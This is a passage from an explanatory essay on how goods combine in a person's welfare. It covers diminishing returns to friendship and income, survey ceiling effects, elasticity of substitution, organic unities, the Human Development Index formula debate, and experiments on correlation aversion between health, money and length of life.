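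Diener, Ng and Tov (2008), in *Balance in Life and Declining Marginal Utility of Diverse Resources*, asked people how many years of life they would give up for various amounts of a good. Income had a declining marginal value, but for other goods people preferred an ideal amount to a larger one. As Kushlev and colleagues describe the results, participants imagining a 90-year life would give up almost 22 years to socialise for two hours a day, but only 18.9 years to socialise for eight. Eight hours of company a day leave little time for anything else after work and sleep, so the lower figure may reflect what the extra hours would displace rather than friendship becoming bad.

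Ren, Stavrova and Loh (2022), in *Nonlinear effect of social interaction quantity on psychological well-being*, tested whether the benefit of social interaction levels off or reverses, using six studies with 161,836 participants. In an experiment, they told students that their future jobs would involve rare, moderate or constant interaction and asked how satisfied they expected to be. They also surveyed adults in 29 European countries and followed a Dutch panel for ten years. Across the studies, the benefit of more interaction shrank to almost nothing but did not turn negative. This supports a plateau rather than a peak, at least for the amounts of contact that ordinary people have.

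Many of these comparisons are between different people, and sociable people may differ from solitary ones in other ways. Luo, Macdonald and Hülür (2022) partly avoided this problem in *Not "The More The Merrier"* by comparing each person's busier days with the same person's quieter ones. They followed 116 Swiss adults aged 65 to 94 for 21 days and also reported diminishing returns.

### Income and the limits of survey scales

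Income has had far more attention than friendship. But in the terminology of *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017), money is only derivatively good, so a curve relating income to happiness describes how well money produces a welfare good. If the curve flattens, later dollars may buy less happiness, but each unit of happiness may still be worth just as much.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries. They found that well-being rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of income, with no satiation point. Such a curve has diminishing returns at every income. A rise from $140,000 to $150,000 adds about a tenth as much well-being as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. The lack of a satiation point is therefore not evidence against diminishing returns, although it is sometimes taken as such.

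Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) seemed to find that emotional well-being stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, based on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found no such plateau in 1,725,994 reports that 33,391 employed Americans made on their phones. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with Mellers on *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), which traced much of the disagreement to how each study had measured happiness.

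Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Among people with high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was already 89 percent of the maximum. A contented person and an ecstatic one would both answer yes to everything, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish degrees of happiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test, on which most healthy people get full marks.

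A scale with a maximum can make returns appear to diminish when they don't. Suppose three people have true happiness levels of 6, 8 and 10 on a scale that stops at 10, and each rise in income adds 2 to everyone's true happiness.

| Income | True levels | Recorded levels | Recorded average | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6, 8, 10 | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | – |
| After one rise | 8, 10, 12 | 8, 10, 10 | 9.33 | 1.33 |
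| After two rises | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| After three rises | 12, 14, 16 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

The recorded gain falls to zero even though the true gain is the same every time. Kushlev and colleagues' score for positive experiences also came from yes-or-no answers, to ten questions. Its average was 70 percent of the maximum, which leaves more room for recorded increases, but some of the flattening after three hours could still be an artefact of the scale.

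Killingsworth's phone survey used a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". When the three researchers reanalysed it, they found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, whose happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and hardly at all above that. They suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster with the logarithm of income above $100,000 than below it, whereas a ceiling would have made it rise more slowly. All these differences are small, with median happiness only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The figures also compare different people instead of following the same people as they grew richer.

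*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared two samples of wealthy people, one of 49 and one of 2,129, with a large American sample with a wide range of incomes. The wealthy people were substantially happier. If there is a satiation point for money, it is probably well above the incomes most surveys cover.

Even a happiness scale with plenty of room at the top may have uneven steps. A move from 50 to 60 may be a larger or smaller change in happiness than a move from 80 to 90, so a logarithmic curve in the reports could be a straight line in happiness itself. The plateau among the least happy does not depend on the size of the steps. If the person at the 15th percentile gives the same answer at every income above $100,000, renumbering the answers cannot turn that into a rise. But the acceleration among the happiest could disappear under a different numbering, and so could the diminishing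 returns in the rest of the curve.

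## When one good changes the value of another

Friends make Ruth's music worth more under the product rule but not under the square-root rule. Economists have a single family of functions that can rank lives the same way as either rule. The family also includes the weighted sum and a rule under which only the scarcer good counts.

### From perfect substitutes to the scarcest good

With x units of music, y units of friendship and equal weights, a constant-elasticity function is

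W = (½xʳ + ½yʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one good replaces the other. If σ is infinite, r is 1 and W is the ordinary average. As σ approaches 1, r approaches zero and W approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product xy. When σ is ½, W is the harmonic mean, and as σ approaches zero, W approaches the smaller of the two amounts.

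The table compares a life with nine units of music and one of friendship to a life with five of each.

| Rule | σ | Score of (9, 1) | Score of (5, 5) | Exchange rate at (9, 1): music per unit of friendship | Music that makes (x, 1) as good as (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Squared mean of square roots | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12.1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
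| Harmonic mean | ½ | 1.8 | 5 | 81 | no amount is enough |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The exchange rate in the fifth column applies to very small losses of friendship and equals (x/y)^(1/σ). The elasticity is constant in the sense that a given proportional change in the mix always has the same proportional effect on this rate. The ratio of music to friendship must quadruple for the rate to double if σ is 2, but it must rise by only 41 percent if σ is ½.

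The geometric mean, where σ = 1, is the dividing case. Music can then make up for any shortage of friendship except a complete absence. If σ is above 1, enough music can make up even for having no friends at all, as it did under the square-root rule. If σ is below 1, even a small shortage of friendship can limit how good the whole life can be, however much music it contains. Under the harmonic mean, for example, Ruth's welfare always stays below twice her amount of friendship, so with one unit of friendship she can never reach 2.

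All five rules score the even life at 5, so they differ only in how heavily they penalise unevenness. Fleurbaey (2018) points out in *On Human Development Indicators* that complementarity in this family of rules is formally the same as aversion to inequality, with the components of a life in place of the members of a society.

Apart from the minimum, every rule in the table ranks lives in the same way as some sum of separate contributions. The geometric mean ranks them as ln x + ln y does, and the harmonic mean as −1/x − 1/y does. These are additive views with diminishing returns, and a lower σ means only that the returns diminish faster, not that the goods interact more. The minimum can't be matched by such a sum. Under it, a fifth unit of music adds nothing to Ruth's life if she has one unit of friendship but adds something if she has five, whereas a separate contribution from music would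 be the same in both cases.

### Three scales for one ranking

The word "complements" is therefore ambiguous, as renumbering the product rule showed. Renumbering the square-root rule shows the same thing. Suppose Ruth's music rises from one unit to four. The table shows how much she gains on three scales when she has one unit of friendship and when she has four.

| Scale | Gain with one unit of friendship | Gain with four units | Interaction |
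|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 1 | 1 | none |
| (√x + √y)² | 5 | 7 | positive |
| ln(√x + √y) | 0.41 | 0.29 | negative |

The three scales rank all lives in the same order, so people who disagree about whether friendship enhances music could still make all the same choices between lives when the outcomes are certain.

Squaring stretches the upper part of the scale more than the lower part. A life with more friendship starts with a higher score, so squaring enlarges the same gain from music more. Taking logarithms compresses the upper part. In general, replacing a score W with φ(W) changes the interaction from W_xy to φ′(W) × W_xy + φ″(W) × W_x × W_y, where W_x and W_y are the marginal values of the two goods. Both marginal values are positive, so the second term is positive if φ bends upward and negative if it bends downward. If φ bends sharply enough, the second term can outweigh the first.

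Hicks and Allen gave up the marginal-utility test for this reason, and complementarity became one of the most debated concepts of the 1930s, according to *Complementarity and Demand Theory* (Lenfant, 2006). Hicks's replacement uses only the ranking. Suppose one good becomes more expensive and the person receives just enough extra income to stay equally well off. If she then takes less of a second good too, the two are complements. When there are only two goods, they can never be complements by this test, because taking less of both would leave her worse off. So friendship and music are not complements for Ruth by Hicks's test, even under the minimum rule.

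Other economists kept the old test but tried to settle which scale to apply it to. Samuelson, for example, in *Complementarity* (1974), measures how well off people are by the smallest income that would leave them equally well off at fixed prices. Ruth could use hours instead of money. If a unit of either good takes an hour, a life is worth (√x + √y)²/2 hours under the square-root ranking. Raising her music from one unit to four is worth 2.5 hours if she has one unit of friendship and 3.5 if she has four, so the goods are complements.

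Kannai (1979), in *The ALEP Definition of Complementarity and Least Concave Utility Functions*, suggests another scale, the least concave of the concave functions that represent a ranking. (ALEP stands for Auspitz, Lieben, Edgeworth and Pareto, the economists behind the old test.) Bending this function further downward yields all the others. For Ruth's square-root ranking it is again (√x + √y)², up to a choice of unit, so her goods are complements on this scale too. The same is true of any two goods under every constant-elasticity ranking except the linear one.

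Both proposals give a definite answer, but neither gives much reason to think it is about welfare. On either scale, doubling both Ruth's friendship and her music doubles her score. If a life with twice as much of everything is less than twice as good, as Hooker's view of diminishing returns suggests, these scales overstate gains at the top, and the interaction may be just a by-product of that overstatement.

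### When a ranking can be written as a sum

Some interactions remain under every change of scale. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem about when a ranking can be written as a sum of separate contributions. It assumes that at least three goods matter, that their amounts can vary smoothly and in any combination, that a person can rank all the lives consistently, and that tiny changes in amounts never make the ranking jump. Under these conditions, the ranking can be written as a sum exactly when, for any two lives with the same amounts of some goods, changing those amounts equally in both lives never changes which life is better.

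Suppose Ruth also cares about knowledge, and her welfare is friendship times music, plus knowledge. She can have either one more unit of music or three more of knowledge. The knowledge adds 3 to her welfare, while the music adds 2 if she has two units of friendship and 4 if she has four, so she should take the knowledge in the first case and the music in the second. Which option is better depends on how much friendship she has, even though neither option changes it. Her ranking therefore fails Debreu's test, and no renumbering of her welfare levels will turn it into a sum.

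In this example, friendship changes the exchange rate between music and knowledge, so we can tell that it affects the value of music without a scale for measuring welfare. If Ruth's welfare were instead the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, that rate would be the same however many friends she had. Looking at three goods at a time therefore helps us tell whether goods interact.

With only two goods, the test is too easy to pass, since it requires only that more music is always better, or always worse, whatever the amount of friendship. A ranking of two goods can be written as a sum only if trade-offs between them also always combine in the following way. Suppose raising music from one unit to four makes up for friendship falling from four units to one, and raising music from four to nine makes up for friendship falling from nine to four. Then raising music from one to nine must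 make up for friendship falling from nine to one.

When a ranking passes, the sum that represents it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the square of that sum fits the ranking equally well, so the theorem does not show that the sum measures how good the life is.

### Organic unities

Philosophers usually discuss interaction between goods in terms of what G. E. Moore called organic wholes, which may be worth more or less than the sum of their parts. Moore used the term in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and took the word "organic" from admirers of Hegel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* gives the example of pleasure at someone else's suffering. Moore held that pleasure is always good in itself, so he had to explain why this pleasure makes things worse. He argued that the combination is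 bad enough to outweigh the pleasure it contains.

One could say instead that pleasure at suffering is not good. Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) distinguishes these two readings. On Moore's "holistic" reading, the parts keep their values and the whole has an additional value. On the "conditionality" reading, which Hurka attributes to Christine Korsgaard, the parts change in value when they enter the whole, so the whole needs no additional value.

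In the earlier case, friendship makes each unit of music worth more, and five units of each good give Ruth a welfare of 12.5. On the holistic reading, friendship and music contribute 5 each and their combination contributes 2.5. On the conditionality reading, friendship contributes 5 and the music, now worth 1.5 a unit, contributes 7.5. Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same total in this way, so the choice between them need not affect anyone's decisions.

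It can affect how the total is calculated, though. The extra 2.5 could equally be credited to friendship, at 1.5 a unit. Someone who notices that each good is worth more alongside the other, and so values both at 1.5, will get a total of 15 and count the interaction twice. Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) prefers Moore's reading partly because letting a part's value vary from whole to whole multiplies values needlessly. Hurka notes that hybrid theories of well-being also apply Moore's principle, since they place most or all of the value in a combination such as enjoyed knowledge.

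Moore's principle is weaker than it looks, because diminishing returns alone can make a whole worth less than the sum of its parts. If one concert adds 1 to Ruth's life and two add √2, or about 1.41, the pair is worth less than 2. Diminishing returns can also explain a well-known case from Roderick Chisholm. Suppose that contemplating a beautiful painting is slightly better than listening to a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating the painting and listening to the music still seems to make a better whole than contemplating two exactly similar paintings. Chisholm concluded that it is better, other things equal, to combine dissimilar goods. But an additive view also fits his judgments if paintings contribute 1.1 times the square root of their number and pieces of music contribute the square root of theirs. One painting is then worth 1.1 and one piece of music 1, while a painting with a piece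 of music is worth 2.1 and two paintings about 1.56.

Showing that two goods interact, and not just that each has diminishing returns, requires comparing the welfare gain from the same increase in one good, from the same starting level, across lives with different amounts of the other. This comparison needs a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in welfare. There must also be some reason to accept the scale besides the fact that the goods' contributions add up on it, because choosing it for that reason assumes that the goods don't interact.

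*Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* argues that a scale of differences is the right model for intrinsic value. The rival model, which Moore's talk of sums of parts encourages, treats values like lengths that can be laid end to end, and it requires each part to have a value on its own. Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* holds that the question of whether value is additive matters only when parts and wholes can both exist independently. A friendship can hardly exist without a life around it, and it is hard to say what it would be worth if it could. A scale of differences avoids this problem because it only requires comparing four complete lives, with more or less of each good.

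Choices under risk are one possible source of such a scale. Suppose Ruth can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her a life with either one unit each of music and friendship or four units of each. The second gives her either one unit of music and four of friendship or the reverse. If √x + √y measures her welfare, both tosses average 3. If the square of that sum measures it, the first toss is better, averaging 10 rather than 9. If the logarithm of the sum measures it, the second is better. Her preference between the tosses, or her indifference, would distinguish the three scales if it depends on how much better each life is and not on a separate dislike of risk.

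### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has had to choose among these functions. Its Human Development Index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. The UNDP converts each into a score between 0 and 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum, and uses the logarithm of income. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010 and has been their geometric mean since then, which changed σ from infinity to 1. The index covers countries rather than people, and income is not a welfare good, but the dispute over the change was largely about the shape of the function.

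UNDP said it changed the formula because the old one made the three dimensions perfect substitutes, while the new one "captures how well rounded a country's performance is" (2010 report, quoted in Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez, then UNDP's head of research on the report, gave the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. Such a country should put more emphasis on health than before, he argued, but the old formula gave an improvement in health the same weight whatever the country's level of health.

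The effect is modest for most countries. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. Raising the education score by 0.1 would add 0.040 to the index, and raising the health score by the same amount would add 0.026. Under the old formula, each would add 0.033. Within the education score, UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean to combine a score for the schooling adults have had with one for the schooling children can expect. It treats these two as perfect substitutes because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school.

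In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected to how the new formula traded off income against life expectancy. According to Ravallion, it made an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe worth 51 cents of income per person. A policy that lowered life expectancy there by a year and raised average income by 52 cents a year would have counted as progress. In the richest countries an extra year was worth about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much, although their incomes were only about 460 times as high.

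This happens because the geometric mean multiplies the scores, so even a small increase in a score near zero raises the product by a large proportion. Zimbabwe's income was $176 a head and the minimum on the scale was $163, so its income score was about 0.01. The table uses UNDP's current minimum and maximum values to show how much the form of the function matters at different incomes. It gives the income that makes up for a year of life expectancy in Benin, and in an imaginary country with Benin's life expectancy but an income of only $110. The middle rule adds the square roots of the three scores.

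| Income per person | Arithmetic mean | Sum of square roots | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,806 (Benin) | $388 | $363 | $339 |
| $110 | $11.20 | $1.70 | $0.26 |

In Benin the three rules nearly agree, but in the poorer country the arithmetic mean makes a year of life worth more than forty times as much as the geometric mean does. Even the arithmetic figure is low, because the logarithm already gives each dollar much more weight in a poor country.

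Rodríguez replied that the index is not a utility function but a measure of capabilities, the conditions people have for building a meaningful life. On this account, the huge ratio arises mainly because extra income does almost nothing for capabilities in rich countries. This helps explain the ratio but not the 51 cents. Ravallion (2010) answered in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that the weight on longevity had also fallen, especially in poor countries. Whatever the index measures, it would still have risen if Zimbabweans had given up a year of life for 52 cents.

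A better defence is that the minimum was set at the wrong level. If the minimum income had been $100 instead of $163, and nothing else had changed, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about seven times as much. Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss the general problem of combining dimensions measured on different types of scale, and the two means illustrate it. Under an arithmetic mean, the ranking depends on the size of each dimension's units but not on where its zero lies. The reverse is true under a geometric mean. When UNDP switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, it therefore made the ranking depend on where the zeros lie.

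A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the zero for each component has to mark a level so bad that nothing else can help. In Anand's example, a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and zero for income. If its health score rises to 0.8, the old index rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the new one stays at zero. Fleurbaey accepts this result for catastrophes and asks UNDP to set its zeros accordingly. UNDP has not done so for schooling. It justifies a minimum of zero years on the grounds that societies can subsist without formal education, which is a good reason not to treat zero years as a catastrophe. Fleurbaey observes that people who cannot read may have rich lives, and suggests placing the zero below any actual amount of schooling.

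Anand's main objection is that, with the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy adds more to the index in a rich, well-educated country than in a poor one with the same life expectancy. Anand thinks a year of life should count equally everywhere and wants to return to the arithmetic mean. But this interaction between components depends on the scale. The logarithm of the index ranks countries identically, and the extra year adds the same amount to it in both countries. In 1991 the economist Meghnad Desai proposed adding logarithms so that deprivations would be multiplicative, "each feeding off the other", but in a sum of logarithms the effect of each deprivation does not depend on the others.

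Anand replies that the logarithm of the index is not the index. The reply is fair, because UNDP uses the size of changes as well as the ranking. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), for example, compares a global rise of 0.001 in 2025 with rises of about 0.005 a year before 2020. So Anand's objection applies to the published numbers but gives no reason to reject the ranking. Ravallion's objection applies to both, because rescaling the index does not change the exchange rate between its components.

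Fleurbaey also defends the interaction itself. An extra year is better for the person who lives it if it comes with good health and enough money, and anyone would rather spend it with Italy's income and education than with Zimbabwe's. This doesn't mean that saving lives in Italy matters more, because the priority given to people who are badly off is separate from how much a year benefits someone, and belongs in a separate function that combines the welfare of different people or countries. This seems a good answer to Anand but not to Ravallion, because giving Zimbabwe more priority would leave the exchange rate between income and longevity within Zimbabwe at 51 cents.

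Ravallion agreed that perfect substitutability was a defect but denied that a geometric mean was needed to remove it. He recommended an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which adds up a concave function of each score, like the square roots in the table. This gives each dimension diminishing returns without any interaction, and a zero in one dimension does not by itself make the whole index zero. Zambrano's *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* (2017) finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates than the Human Development Index but rank countries less sensibly. Zambrano traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them.

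Fleurbaey proposes estimating the degree of complementarity between longevity, education and income from surveys that ask people about their circumstances and how satisfied they are with their lives, rather than leaving the choice of function to theorists alone. His reason is that complementarity concerns what is good for each person, and people may differ. Some may need to do reasonably well in all three, while others are content to succeed in one.

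## What choices about health, money and risk reveal

Choices under risk, like surveys of satisfaction, can show how goods combine. Suppose Ruth can choose between two coin tosses. The split toss gives her either good health with little money or poor health with plenty of money. The all-or-nothing toss gives her either good health with plenty of money or poor health with little money.

Both tosses offer an even chance of good health and an even chance of plenty of money. They differ only in which state of health goes with which income. If health and money contribute separately to Ruth's welfare, her average welfare is the same for both tosses. The table shows this case and two others.

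| Life | Separate contributions | Rivals | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor health, little money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor health, plenty of money | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Good health, little money | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Good health, plenty of money | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the split toss | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Average of the all-or-nothing toss | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If health and money are rivals, extra money adds 5 to Ruth's welfare when her health is poor and 4 when it is good. She should choose the split toss, which gives her the money when it adds more to her welfare. If they are complements, extra money adds 3 in poor health and 6 in good health, so she should choose the all-or-nothing toss. Economists usually call rival goods "substitutes", but perfect substitutes belong in the column for separate contributions, since neither affects what the other is worth.

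Economists call a consistent preference for split tosses "correlation aversion", and the opposite preference "correlation seeking". Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, brought the idea into economics as a new kind of risk aversion, which can arise only when more than one good is at stake, and showed that additive utility functions do not have it. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, set out the connection with marginal value. If Ruth prefers the split toss, then

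u(good, little) + u(poor, plenty) > u(good, plenty) + u(poor, little),

where u is her utility. Moving one term to each side gives

u(poor, plenty) − u(poor, little) > u(good, plenty) − u(good, little).

The left side is what extra money is worth to her in poor health, and the right side is what it is worth in good health. Eeckhoudt and colleagues do not treat either preference as more rational. One person may think money is less useful to someone too ill to enjoy it, while another may think it is more useful because it can make an illness easier to live with.

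As with the earlier tosses, a separate dislike of risk could also explain Ruth's choice. Only the all-or-nothing toss can leave her with both poor health and little money, so she might avoid it out of caution even if she thinks health and money contribute separately. Preferring the split toss is therefore weak evidence that two goods are rivals. There is better evidence that they are complements when someone prefers the all-or-nothing toss, because a cautious person would otherwise avoid it.

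### Coin tosses in the laboratory

Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, put such choices to 98 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Participants imagined having €240,000 and 40 years left to live. In one question, the split toss added either €44,000 or seven years, and the all-or-nothing toss added both or neither. About three-quarters chose the split toss. Across three questions of this kind, 79 percent chose it at least twice.

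The pattern reversed when the tosses involved losses. Only 29 percent usually preferred to lose just one of the two, money or years. Most preferred to risk losing both for the chance of losing neither.

The two results probably differ because people treat gains and losses differently. A single utility function could fit both if money and years were rivals above €240,000 and 40 years and complements below, but the experimenters chose that starting point, and it is hard to believe that the relationship reverses just there. Participants who avoided ordinary gambles, with only money or only years at stake, were also more likely to split the gains, and those who took ordinary gambles with losses were more likely to risk losing both. Their answers may therefore show more about how they approach risk than about how health and money combine.

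Correlation aversion also appears between things that have little to do with each other. Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, paired a person's money with waiting time and with someone else's money. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* reports an experiment in which subjects, on average, disliked tosses that paired a high payment at one date with a high payment at another. A general wish to avoid having everything go wrong at once would explain all of these results.

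However, caution cannot explain what people choose when the two goods are the length of a life and its quality. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, asked 121 business students to choose between tosses such as these:

- **Split:** 40 years at 40 percent of full health, or 20 years at 60 percent.
- **All-or-nothing:** 40 years at 60 percent of full health, or 20 years at 40 percent.

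Some 96 percent of the students usually chose the all-or-nothing toss, although it risks a life that is both short and unhealthy. This is the clearest evidence of complements from any of these experiments, but a simple explanation is that people enjoy good health for as long as they live. If we multiply years by quality, as health economists do to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the all-or-nothing toss offers 24 or 8 healthy years, an average of 16, and the split toss offers 16 or 12, an average of 14. Better health is worth more in a longer life because the person has it for more years, and each healthy year may still be worth exactly as much as any other. The result shows how to combine a good with the length of time a person has it, which is a different question from how friendship combines with knowledge.

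Results for health and money also matter for health insurance, which moves money from times when people are well to times when they are ill. Mignon found in a laboratory experiment that correlation-averse people bought more of it, as expected if they think money does more good in poor health. Maltepe also found correlation aversion between health and wealth, using an online questionnaire, in the master's thesis *Multivariate risk attitudes for quality of life and money* (2020).

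*Explaining the long-term care insurance puzzle* (Crainich, Goldzahl and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment in France on why few people insure themselves against the cost of care in old age. It found that correlation seeking was part of the explanation, along with how much people cared about quality of life relative to wealth. Someone who expects to get little out of money when frail has less reason to save for that time. However, correlation aversion did not explain why some participants bought too much insurance.

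### A formula for two goods

The coin toss reveals the sign of an interaction but not its size. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives a formula that measures both:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁u₂.

Here u₁ scores health from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, u₂ does the same for money, and u scores the combination, also from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the score of a life with the best health and the least money. To find it, we can ask Ruth to choose between having that life for certain and taking a gamble that gives her either the best combination or the worst. If she is indifferent when the best combination has a probability of 0.6, k₁ is 0.6. We find k₂ by asking the same question about a life with the most money and the worst health.

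These two answers determine k. When both goods are at their best, u₁, u₂ and u all equal 1, so 1 = k₁ + k₂ + k·k₁·k₂, and therefore

k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂).

If k₁ and k₂ add up to more than 1, k is negative and the goods are rivals. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and the goods are complements. If they add up to exactly 1, k is zero and the formula is a simple sum. Dividing the table's scores by 10 gives constants of 0.6 and 0.5 for the rivals, so k is about −0.33, and 0.4 and 0.3 for the complements, so k is 2.5. The rule agrees with the coin toss, because the split toss averages (k₁ + k₂)/2 and the all-or-nothing toss averages one half.

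The formula requires what Keeney (1973), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, called utility independence. Ruth's choices among gambles that affect only her health must not depend on how much money she has, and her choices among gambles that affect only her money must not depend on how healthy she is. *Multiattribute risk linearity* (1993) notes that analysts typically assume this condition and proposes a model for cases in which it fails.

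Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon tested half of the condition for length and quality of life: whether choices about risks to quality depend on length. Students chose how intensively to treat an illness. At full intensity, the treatment had an even chance of raising their quality of life from 60 percent to 100 or lowering it to 50, and lower intensities reduced both effects. The average intensity they chose was 64 percent with 20 years to live, 63 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 40, as utility independence predicts. But the median fell from 74 percent to 60, and only 41 percent of students gave the same answer when they faced one of these questions again, so noise in the answers could hide a real dependence on length of life.

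### Interaction in a health index

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 applies a version of the formula to eight attributes of health: vision, hearing, speech, mobility, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. David Feeny and colleagues published its scoring rule in 2002. They interviewed about 500 randomly chosen residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 16 or over, who rated health states on a scale and compared them with gambles between better and worse states.

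The rule multiplies eight numbers, one for each attribute, and then rescales the product so that full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. Someone who is blind or deaf but otherwise healthy scores 0.47, and someone who is both blind and deaf scores 0.14. Hearing therefore adds 0.53 to the score of a sighted person but only 0.33 to that of a blind person, so the index treats sight and hearing as complements. Keeney and Raiffa's rule gives the same answer. If we rescale the scores so that the deafblind state is 0 and full health is 1, k₁ and k₂ are each about 0.38 and add up to 0.76.

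This result is surprising for sight and hearing, since blind people rely on hearing for much that others do by sight. But the index uses a single interaction constant for every pair of attributes, so it could not make hearing more valuable to blind people while making, say, mobility less valuable to people in severe pain. The constant may fit the Hamilton interviews as a whole because one severe problem already spoils much of a day, leaving less for another to spoil. It would then be a reasonable average over many pairs but poor evidence about any particular pair, such as sight and hearing.

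### Whether illness makes money worth less

Another way to look for interaction is to follow people as their health changes. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2008) used the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same older Americans every few years. They compared how much reported well-being fell among richer and poorer people as they developed chronic diseases. They concentrated on people with health insurance who had left the labour force, to keep illness from changing what people could afford.

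Suppose illness lowers a poorer person's happiness from 6 to 5 and a richer person's from 8 to 6.5. The higher income adds 2 points when both are well but 1.5 when both are ill, a quarter less. In Finkelstein and colleagues' central estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases similarly reduced the marginal value of consumption, by 11 percent. The version of their paper published in 2013 gives a range of 10 to 25 percent. On these figures, health and consumption are complements, provided that a point of happiness means the same at different levels of the scale.

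Later results conflict with this. *The value of health* reports that Kools and Knoef applied the same approach to European data and found that money was worth more to people in bad health, and suggests that public services in European health systems may explain the difference.

Kanninen, Böckerman and Suoniemi (2025), in *Income–Well‐Being Gradient in Sickness and Health*, also found that money was worth more to people when they were sick. They studied 6,994 German workers who had been off sick for more than six weeks in some years but not in others. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.97 in healthy years and 6.65 in sick ones, and the gap was smaller at higher incomes. They could not tell whether people were still ill when they answered. The estimates also rely partly on comparing people with different incomes, who may differ in education and many other ways.

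Kanninen and colleagues describe illness as having a fixed cost, as if it took away part of a person's income. Such a cost can raise the marginal value of money by leaving the person less to spend on enjoyment, even if health does not affect the value of what money buys. Suppose the welfare Ruth gets from concerts, meals and travel equals the square root of what she spends on them. With 25 units to spend, another unit adds about 0.10. If she falls ill and has to spend 9 units on help at home, she has 16 left, and another unit adds about 0.12.

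De Donder and Leroux's distinction between the marginal value of income and that of everyday consumption suggests how the conflicting results might fit together. In their model, people who need long-term care get less out of everyday consumption, but an extra euro of income may be worth more or less to them than to healthy people, depending on their income, whether they have insurance, and how averse they are to risk in everyday consumption and in spending on care. Severity may matter too. Eeckhoudt and colleagues report that Viscusi and Evans found in 1990 that workplace injuries made money worth less, but a year later, looking only at minor injuries, found the opposite in almost every case. This may be because a minor injury such as a burned hand creates expenses but hardly affects people's ability to enjoy what money buys, which a broken back may greatly reduce.

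### Surveys that trade happiness against other goods

Most of this research concerns health and money, but some economists have asked people to choose between described lives that differ in happiness and other goods. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos (2017) put such choices to about 13,000 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents chose, for example, between a happier life with less income and a less happy life with more. Other questions set happiness against health, family, career success or education. Most people favoured happiness in most of the comparisons, and respondents were most willing to give it up for physical health.

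These choices show which of two goods matters more, but not whether they interact. In the table of Ruth's lives, good health with little money beats poor health with plenty by 6 to 5 when the goods are rivals and by 4 to 3 when they are complements, so she would give the same answer in both cases. In Keeney and Raiffa's terms, her answer shows that k₁ is larger than k₂, but the interaction depends on whether k₁ and k₂ add up to more than 1.

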